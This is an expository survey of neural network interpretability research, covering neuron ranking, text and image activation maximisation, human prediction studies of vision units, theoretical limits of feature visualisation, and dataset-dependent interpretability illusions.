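Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a neuron that tracked sentiment. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. The dataset contained more than 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes, and training took about a month on four graphics processors.

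They then ran the network on labelled reviews and trained a simple classifier on its final activations to separate positive reviews from negative ones. One unit stood out, and the distribution of its values on film reviews from IMDB had two distinct peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

| Method | Accuracy on IMDB test reviews |
|---|---|
| Earlier supervised method based on short word sequences | 91.87% |
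| A threshold on the sentiment unit alone | 92.30% |
| Classifier using all 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Best result at the time | 94.09% |

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network wrote positive reviews when the value was 1 and negative ones when it was −1, which is good evidence that the unit affects what the network writes. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

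Radford and colleagues concluded that the sentiment unit contains almost everything the network retains about sentiment, because adding the other 4,095 units improved accuracy by only 0.58 points. But the improvement would be just as small if hundreds of other units carried copies of the same information. A better test would be to train a classifier on every unit except the sentiment unit.

### Ranking neurons with NeuroX

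Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ran a test of that kind for grammar. They trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of a translation network, then ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. For English, the classifier was 93.5 percent accurate with all the neurons, 89.1 percent when retrained on the top tenth of the ranking, and 80.6 percent when retrained on the bottom tenth. The information was therefore spread widely but unevenly. However, giving every word its most common part of speech is 91.6 percent accurate, so much of the classifier's accuracy may come from neurons that simply help identify the word.

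Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons without any labels. They trained three networks on different parts of the data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network, assuming that separate networks would all learn whatever matters most. Switching off the top 50 neurons lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while switching off the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Neurons that were highly informative about parts of speech mattered less to translation than those that ranked highly by correlation.

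To see what individual neurons responded to, the researchers listed the ten words that activated each one most. They labelled one neuron "month" after its list included August, July and January, though the list also included "presidential". The list for a "negation" neuron had "no", "not" and "nothing", but also "appeal". Ten words aren't enough to tell whether the odd ones are noise or signs of a second function. Another neuron had high positive values on verbs like "supports" and large negative values on past-tense verbs like "misappropriated", so a list of its top words would include only the first kind.

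*NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) put these methods into a toolkit. Users could rank neurons, view them as coloured text or lists of top words, and switch them off or change their values to see how the translation changed. *ConceptTracer* (2026) takes a similar approach, using two measures from information theory to relate individual neurons to concepts chosen in advance. It describes such tools as underexplored compared with methods that train a second model on the activations.

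### Why gradient ascent fails on text

None of these tools constructed an input from scratch, as activation maximisation does for images. This is hard with text because words, unlike pixels, can't change gradually.

A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Gradient ascent can adjust those numbers, but it soon arrives at vectors that don't belong to any token. Suppose the embedding of "green" is (1, 0), the embedding of "red" is (0, 1), and a neuron's activation is the product of the two numbers in the vector. Gradient ascent might find (0.5, 0.5), where the activation is 0.25. Replacing that vector with the nearest token's embedding would reduce the activation to 0, because it is 0 for both "green" and "red".

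Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to get around this for BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018. They gave the model a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and used gradients to adjust the weights, which came from

softmax(scores / t)

The softmax function makes the weights positive numbers that add up to 1. The temperature, t, controls how evenly they are spread. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45 at t = 5, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at t = 0.1. Gradually lowering t allows mixtures of tokens early in the search and then forces the result towards a single token. The method had worked moderately well on smaller models.

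Each search started from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that most activated the neuron, so it should have at least matched that sentence's activation. Some searches increased it, in one case from 0.0436 to 0.0570. But the sentences quickly turned into gibberish, and many searches ended with a lower activation than they started with. Even changing a single word didn't work reliably.

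Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons. In one search, "hands" was the best word for the position but had a very low weight in the mixture. As the temperature fell, the search discarded it, leaving only three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. The second reason is that similar words can have very different effects. One neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the nearest embeddings, so the gradient did not lead towards "for".

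### Searching over real tokens

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, got much better results by never leaving the set of real tokens. Their method adapts an algorithm that other researchers had designed to find prompts that make chatbots misbehave. It looks for a text t that maximises

f(t) − λ · (average surprise per token)

where f(t) is the neuron's activation. The surprise (cross-entropy) is low when the language model finds each token likely given the ones before it, so a larger λ favours more fluent text. The best value of λ varies from neuron to neuron, so the method tries eight at once.

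1. Start with eight random texts, each 12 tokens long.
2. For every position in each text, use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the objective, and shortlist the best 512.
3. Make 32 variants of each text by swapping one token for a shortlisted one.
4. Run the model on all the variants to measure their real activations and fluency.
5. Keep the best variant for each of the eight values of λ, and repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one text, which helps the search escape dead ends.

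The gradient only suggests candidates, so a bad estimate costs little. One search took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor.

They studied one neuron in detail in Pythia, a model with 12 billion weights. It responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and also to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example, if" also activated it strongly, which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. Someone looking through a dataset would be unlikely to find these combinations. For equally fluent text, their search reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training data.

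The method also has limits. Sixty searches for this neuron, starting from different random texts, reached maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single search could easily have missed the pattern. For another neuron, the optimised texts contained list numbering, words like "modules" and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what it did. When they optimised for random directions instead of neurons and accepted only fluent results, scanning 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than optimisation.

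Fluency may matter less than they assumed. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared search methods on 486 features that sparse autoencoders had learned from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their method first builds several separate groups of texts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them by swapping tokens. It reached a higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' method on 78.6 percent of the features. Three raters judged how clearly the optimised texts showed each feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to the older chatbot-attack algorithm made no significant difference to the ratings of its texts, but texts with higher activations tended to be clearer, even when they were ungrammatical.

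### Neurons as keys and values

Meanwhile, most researchers kept reading top-activating examples. Geva and colleagues did this systematically for a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. They called an MLP neuron's input vector, k, its key and its output vector, v, its value.

For the keys, they sampled ten neurons from each layer and found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6, and these patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the openings.

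In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were "shallow", such as a shared last word. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, patterns of meaning were more common, and a neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In a second test with 1,600 neurons, deleting the last token changed the activation less in the upper layers, which supports the idea that those neurons depended less on a particular final word.

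The full list for one fifth-layer neuron shows how much a label can leave out. Of its 25 openings, 21 end in "press", sometimes meaning newspapers and sometimes pressing a button, and another concerns news. The other three fit neither pattern. Two of them end in "switched", but a pattern had to appear in at least three openings to be counted. Only one person annotated each neuron, and nobody annotated random directions for comparison, so it is hard to know how many patterns a determined reader would find in any 25 similar texts.

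Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's vocabulary matrix to get a ranking of possible next words. They then checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that came next in the neuron's top example. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for random guesses. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92 percent of its top 50 examples, including one that read "owing in large".

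A rate of 3.5 percent is far above chance, but the top word was still wrong for most neurons, even in the upper layers. The method assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, which may explain why it fails lower down. Neurons also work in large groups. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's own top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. Later work, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, still describes MLP neurons as key-value memories.

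### Training models to have clearer neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the network instead of the display. They suspected that many neurons were hard to read because of superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. So they replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with one that discourages spreading a concept over many neurons:

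SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax runs over all the neurons in the layer, so a large value in one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others. In a layer of four neurons, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) barely change, becoming about (3.79, 0, 0, 0). The values (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length, but they shrink to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

Raters looked at the examples that most activated each neuron, without knowing which kind of model they came from. They quickly formed a hypothesis for 35 percent of neurons in ordinary models and 60 percent in SoLU models. The SoLU models performed about as well as the ordinary ones. Nobody then tested each hypothesis, so these percentages measure how many neurons look understandable at a glance.

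The researchers also worried that SoLU made some concepts clearer by hiding others. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, and the researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step that rescales the layer's activations. That step can enlarge small values again, so a network could still spread a concept across many neurons, with activations too small to appear among any neuron's top examples. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement overall because it let them understand more neurons.

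### Neuroscope

Neel Nanda, who had worked on the SoLU study, launched the website Neuroscope in 2022. It did for language models some of what Microscope had done for vision models. Each neuron had a page showing the 20 dataset texts that activated it most, coloured token by token. The site covered OpenAI's GPT-2 models and small models that Nanda had trained for interpretability research, many of them with SoLU. The pages had no written descriptions of the neurons, though language models soon began writing such descriptions elsewhere.

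Nanda warned that top examples can be misleading and recommended using them as a starting point for further tests. He cited a 2021 study of BERT in which the same neuron seemed to mean different things depending on the dataset. Thompson and colleagues found that activations above 5 in Pythia's "example" neuron nearly always came from phrases like "for example", while many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5, so a page with only the top 20 texts would probably show nothing but the phrases.

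## Whether the pictures help people predict a vision neuron

Visitors to Microscope and Neuroscope had to decide for themselves whether they understood a neuron. People can feel sure after seeing a few examples and still be wrong, so a better test is whether they can predict how the neuron will respond to a new input. In 2020 researchers began running this test with neurons from vision models.

### Choosing between two photographs

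*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a task that later studies reused. One side of the participant's screen shows nine reference images that activate one channel of a network very strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it very weakly. The middle shows two new photographs, one that activates the channel strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant picks the photograph they think activates the channel more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

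For example, the strong reference images might all contain stripes, while the weak ones are plain. If the two new photographs show a zebra and an empty sky, the participant should pick the zebra, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

Borowski and colleagues compared two kinds of reference image. The natural images were the photographs among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that activated the channel most and least. The optimised images came from the 2017 procedure in *Feature Visualization*, which can search for an image that activates a channel as strongly or as weakly as possible. In a third condition, participants saw no reference images. The two new photographs also came from the extremes of the channel's activation ranking, because the researchers wanted to measure the most the reference images could help.

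In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels of InceptionV1. They were right 82 percent of the time with optimised images, 92 percent with natural images, and close to chance with no reference images. Optimised images therefore helped, but less than natural images, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with natural images and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

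The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without a background in the field, and covered 80 channels. It also varied how many reference images people saw.

| Reference images | Natural | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 73% | 64% |

Accuracy with optimised images differed by 10 points between the two experiments when the layout was the same. The experiments used different people and mostly different channels, so the exact size of the gap between natural and optimised images is uncertain, but natural images led to higher accuracy in every layout. Experts did no better than other participants. Choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on having sampled channels that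 were unusually hard to interpret.

Results varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images and nine did with natural images. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel is very few, but these differences are a reason to look at both kinds of image when studying a particular neuron.

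Participants could answer correctly without understanding the channel. Some said they looked for the photograph that resembled the weak reference images and chose the other one. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right answer, and couldn't tell how participants had found it.

Optimised images may have given weaker results because they activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the natural images did, so they may show how a channel behaves far outside its usual range. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the best photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so lower activation alone does not make them easier to read.

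### Covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* had recommended optimised images because they separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Asking participants to choose between two photographs doesn't test this separation well. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dog faces will usually still pick the right photograph.

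In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked people to predict how changing an image would affect a channel's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the channel and covered part of each with a flat square of 90×90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel, then chose the copy they thought would activate it more.

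The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and two of the researchers also took the test. The questions covered 18 channels from nine layers of InceptionV1. Each online participant saw only natural images, only optimised images, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, or no reference images.

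Online participants were right 67 percent of the time with optimised images, 66 to 67 percent with the other three kinds of reference image, and 60 percent with no reference images. Optimised images therefore had no measurable advantage over the other kinds. Carelessness is unlikely to explain these results, because the two researchers, who knew exactly what the task involved, scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

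People could beat chance without reference images because the important part of a photograph is often obvious. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have been right 63 percent of the time, and so would always choosing the copy in which the square covered the less varied area, such as blue sky. The reference images improved on these simple rules by only about 4 points. Accuracy varied more between channels than between kinds of reference image. It was high for a few channels, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but close to chance or just above it for most.

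This is evidence against a large causal advantage for optimised images, but the test is coarse. InceptionV1 normally takes images of 224×224 pixels, so the square covers about a sixth of the picture. It would often hide a dog's eye along with much of its face, so knowing which of them mattered would not help a participant. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using a square of fixed size limited how precisely they could cover the responsible part. Removing the eye but keeping the rest of the face would test the original claim more fairly.

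### Newer networks and harder questions

Both studies used only InceptionV1. There was reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret, because fewer neurons should have to respond to several things when a network has more of them, and networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with the two-photograph task. They compared nine models, from InceptionV1 (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others also on 400 million images from the web. Two were vision transformers, and one was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model, and about 30 people answered questions about each unit.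 Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People shown natural images answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to read than InceptionV1, and the vision transformers and ConvNeXt appeared slightly harder. Natural images helped more than optimised images for every model tested with both. The researchers didn't make optimised images for the transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to do it. Optimised images helped more with the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with an ordinary ResNet-50, but natural images still helped far more.

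The 80 percent score comes from photographs at the very ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with the same reference images but less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. A photograph at that level activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of photographs do, but in a dataset of a million images, about 10,000 others activate it more. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell close to chance with optimised ones. The researchers also tested natural reference images with photographs at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and accuracy fell further.

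This might be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the units' activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes two clearly separate kinds of response unlikely, but a smooth curve could still combine several. Some of the CLIP neurons that Goh and colleagues studied responded to different things at medium and high activations. Either way, people who had studied the images that activated a unit most strongly could not predict well how it would behave across the rest of its activation range.

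### Replacing the raters with a program

Testing people on every unit in InceptionV1 would have cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) instead uses a program to do the two-photograph task. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures look.

For a new photograph q, the program calculates its average similarity to the strong reference images, E⁺, and subtracts its average similarity to the weak ones, E⁻:

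Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It does this for the photograph that really does activate the unit strongly, q⁺, and for the one that activates it weakly, q⁻. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. The constant α controls how far a given difference moves p away from 0.5. The researchers set it using 5 percent of the units that people had already rated.

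Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has averages of 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ(q⁺) = 0.3 and Δ(q⁻) = −0.1. The difference, 0.4, is positive, so p is above one half. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

The researchers first compared this score with the human results from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for individual units. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, so random variation would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82.

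They then used the score to predict how accurate people would be on units nobody had tested. In each of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The predicted accuracy averaged 99 percent for the high-scoring units and about 60 percent for the low-scoring ones. When 236 people later took the test, their accuracy was close to these predictions. This is good evidence that the program can stand in for human raters on this task.

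The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Each model's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91. InceptionV1 scored highest, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. In a small exploratory test, features from sparse autoencoders scored no better overall than the original neurons.

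The program predicts human accuracy well by comparing only how the pictures look, without modelling what a unit detects. People may be doing much the same in the human task. A unit will score highly whenever its strong images look alike and differ from its weak ones, even if it hasn't learned a useful concept. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Szegedy and colleagues had similarly found in 2013 that random directions produced groups of similar photographs.

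*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one measure of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and another of whether they contain several distinct meanings. A single accuracy score combines the two. The researchers also ran user studies to check that the measures agreed with human judgement.

### Whether optimised images take the same path

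People may struggle with optimised images because the images look strange, but the network may also process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead, with little or no change in how it classifies photographs. They then looked for a related problem in an unaltered InceptionV1.

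Geirhos and colleagues studied the network's output neurons, because each one corresponds to a known category. If an optimised image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers before the output. For each image, the researchers ranked all the units in a layer by activation, then measured how similar the rankings were between pairs of images. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different categories.

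For example, suppose the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and the optimised cat image. The optimised image scores (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, so it is only slightly more similar to a cat photograph than an aeroplane photograph is.

The average score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs. They accept that a good optimised image might differ from photographs in the early layers because of unusual colours or textures, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

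Defenders of optimised images could reply that some difference is desirable. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, so an optimised image without the sky would activate fewer of the same units, even if the network didn't need the sky. This could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to see why an image that captures the parts of an aeroplane would differ from those photographs almost as much as a photograph of a cat does. The result is a serious problem for using these images to explain how a network recognises an object, step by step. It is weaker evidence about hidden neurons and newer methods, because the test used output neurons and images from the 2017 procedure.

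### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualisation could guarantee. They treat a neuron as a function that takes an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and gives an activation between 0 and 1. They assume the user has the exact images that produce the highest and lowest activations, and knows both activations. The user must then predict the neuron's activation on any other image.

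One rule is to guess halfway between the two activations every time. If they are 0 and 1, the guess is 0.5 and is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem states that no other rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error if all the user knows is that the function is a neural network. For any rule and any visualised neuron, another possible neuron has exactly the same visualisation but makes the rule's worst error at least half the range. A second theorem states that the user can't even reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

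Neurons with identical visualisations can respond differently to other images. Suppose two neurons each take a single pixel as input, and neuron A's activation equals the pixel's brightness. Neuron B's activation rises slowly from 0 to 0.05 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.9, then steeply to 1 at full brightness. Black gives the lowest activation for both neurons and white gives the highest, so their visualisations are identical. But at a brightness of 0.9, A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 0.05. Someone who has only the visualisations would have to guess the same value for both, and would be wrong by at least 0.425 for one of them. A sharper bend in B's response would bring this minimum error closer to 0.5.

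More knowledge about the neuron can help, but it has to be very strong.

| What the user knows about the neuron | Can they reliably predict other activations? |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | No |
| Its activation never falls when a pixel gets brighter | No |
| There is a known limit on how quickly its activation can change | Only whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum, and only if the limit is small |
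| It is a weighted sum of two or more pixels plus a constant | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes |
| Its activation never changes | Yes |

The images that maximise and minimise a function are not enough to predict its output on other images, even if the function is a weighted sum of two pixels. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

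The theorems concern guarantees and worst cases, so they don't conflict with people scoring 82 percent in the two-photograph task. Trained neurons may be far more predictable than the alternatives in the proof, and participants saw several images and already knew a lot about photographs. But the predictions then depend on this extra knowledge for their justification, not on the maximum alone. A neuron's top and bottom photographs have a similar limitation, because knowing the two extremes gives little information about what happens in between. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the images with other methods, including dataset examples.

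### The case for optimised images

Detailed studies of single neurons still give the argument about causes some support. For the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues examined, the optimised images suggested the right hypothesis, though it took drawings to prove it, while the top photographs might have suggested that the neuron detected clocks. The experiment with covered photographs found no such benefit for ordinary viewers across a broader set of channels. The advantage has not been shown to hold in general, and it may depend on the neuron and on having time to follow up.

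Another objection is that the two-photograph task favours natural reference images, because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want explanations of how networks respond to natural inputs. That seems right for someone checking a classifier that will only see photographs, but less convincing for someone who wants to know how the network might fail on unusual images, which none of these experiments tested.

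Another criticism is that the task covers only extreme activations, as Borowski and colleagues warned about their own results. The later experiment confirmed that this matters a great deal, but it also counted against optimised images, which became nearly useless when the photographs were slightly less extreme, while natural images kept some of their value.

Most of these experiments used the 2017 procedure, so newer methods are a more promising defence. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which generates images by matching the activations of real images instead of maximising activation. They asked 58 participants to rate how well an image matched a category name, rate how well an image for a hidden neuron matched that neuron's top photographs, and describe an image in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most informative because participants had no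 hint of the right answer. With VITAL, even the worst descriptions were fairly close to the correct category name.

However, these tasks don't measure whether people can predict a neuron. The descriptions were of category images, which normally don't depend on the output neuron's weights. A clear picture of a candle is therefore evidence that the method can draw candles, not that the neuron responds to everything in the picture. For hidden neurons, participants compared VITAL's images with photographs that strongly activate the neuron. VITAL uses such photographs as its targets and MACO doesn't, so the comparison favoured VITAL.

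*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports similar progress with a method named EnergyDPS. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four generated images for each of 100 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which method had made each set. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear this common theme was from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS scored higher than MACO and another method, DiffExplainer. Hiding the methods' names makes the comparison fairer, but images can have a clear common theme even if that theme isn't what activates the feature.

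The data therefore support the claim that newer images are easier to understand, but they do not yet show that these images explain neurons better than photographs do. The two-photograph task could test this by comparing VITAL or EnergyDPS images with natural images as explanations, and by asking people about new photographs that activate the neuron moderately as well as strongly. The test would be demanding for VITAL, because its images for a hidden neuron would have to help people more than the real photographs used to make them.

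## What the strongest examples leave out

Top examples are a poor guide to a neuron's weaker activations. In 2021, researchers also found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset the examples come from.

### One neuron, three descriptions

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) studied the vector that BERT uses to summarise a sentence, which is the last layer's output for a special marker placed before the first word. The paper called each number in this vector a neuron, although it is part of a layer's output and not a hidden value in an MLP block.

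"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" used sentences from four sources: questions posted on Quora, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia, and a collection of books. For each neuron and each source, annotators read the sentences with the highest activations and looked for a pattern. One neuron's top sentences were about song lyrics in one source, historical events in Wikipedia, and taking objects out of containers in the books. Someone who had seen only one of these sets would probably have felt sure of a description that the other two contradict.

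Annotators studied four sets for each of 25 neurons and found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets, or about 3.2 per neuron. They found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron, whereas a neuron with one meaning everywhere would have the same pattern in all of those sets.

The annotators also read top sentences for 33 random directions and found a pattern in 82 percent of those sets. They found one in 14 percent of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the study has no confidence intervals. With so few neurons and directions, the gap between 80 and 82 percent is too small to be meaningful, but both figures are far above 14 percent.

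Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each dataset covers only a narrow slice of English sentences, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one dataset to the next. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, much like the photographs that Szegedy and colleagues found furthest along random directions. The third cause is annotator error, since people sometimes find a pattern where there is none.

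The match between neurons and random directions may not extend to MLP neurons. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special role. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that the vectors passed between layers don't go through such a function, so there is little reason to expect one coordinate to be more meaningful than a random direction. Bau and colleagues found a clear advantage for the original neurons when they ran their rotation test on a vision network. But narrow datasets and similar-looking neighbours can mislead people about any kind of neuron.

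Training may not be necessary for this effect. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features received similar automatic scores for both kinds of model. A readable set of examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concept they share.

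### Twenty examples out of ten million

Top examples can mislead even when the dataset is very large and perfectly representative. If a neuron fires on 1 percent of a billion tokens, it fires 10 million times, and a page with 20 examples shows only 0.0002 percent of those firings.

Now suppose two unrelated things make the neuron fire. Cause A produces a tenth of the firings, with an average activation of 8, and cause B produces the rest, with an average of 4. Each set follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

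The strongest 20 of the million A firings all exceed about 12.1. A B firing would have to be more than eight standard deviations above the average B firing to make the list, and the chance that any of the nine million B firings is that strong is about 2.5 in a billion. All 20 examples will therefore be A, and the description "fires on A" will fit every one of them, even though it covers only a tenth of the neuron's firings.

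A longer list barely helps, because the strongest B firing will have an activation of about 9.2, which puts it behind more than 100,000 A firings. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that saves a feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 examples from them at random. This gives more variety than taking the top 15, but for this neuron all 15 would still be A.

Dividing the whole range into bands and drawing a few examples from each reveals B at once:

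| Activation | Share of all firings | Share of the band caused by A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 14% | almost none |
| 3 to 6 | 74% | 0.3% |
| 6 to 9 | 10% | 80% |
| Above 9 | 1.6% | almost all |

The middle column matters as much as the examples because it gives how common each band is. Five examples from each band would contain roughly equal numbers of A and B, so without that column a reader might think the two causes were equally frequent. Drawing 20 firings at random avoids this problem but has a 12 percent chance of missing A altogether.

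### Neurons that fire on unrelated word sequences

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons like this in real language models using sparse probing, a method for finding neurons that track a chosen property of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the property from a layer's activations. A sparse probe can use at most k neurons, so setting k to 1 picks out the single neuron that best predicts the property. They trained probes for more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights.

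Some of the properties were compound words, such as "social security", whose two tokens mean something different together than they do apart. For each of 21 compounds, Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the compound from pairs with only one of its words. When the researchers tested these neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, so they were not the dedicated detectors they had appeared to be.

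One neuron in the smallest model fired on "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many others. Gurnee and colleagues first studied it on 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only that list would probably conclude that the neuron detects a fragment of German, and would have no reason to suspect that it also fires on unrelated text. The size of the dataset also affected what the neuron appeared to detect.

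The model can still use such neurons by combining several at once. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to a different set of other sequences, sometimes more strongly. When Gurnee and colleagues added the three activations, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This is direct evidence of superposition in a real language model. It also means that a correct account of each neuron alone could miss what the group does.

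### Text the dataset doesn't contain

A natural response to the BERT result is to check a neuron's description on other datasets, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends. If a neuron seems to respond to song lyrics in one dataset, its top examples in Wikipedia and in books should also be about songs or, if not, have lower activations.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest a more targeted version of this check. One neuron they found seemed to respond to French text. Random samples and averages would almost certainly miss a rare enough second cause, so they recommend looking at the neuron's strongest examples in text that isn't expected to contain French. The neuron did fire there on French names and other words closely tied to France, so "French text" was slightly too narrow a description. The same method works in the worked example. If we remove every text that contains A and rank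 the rest, the top 20 will all be B.

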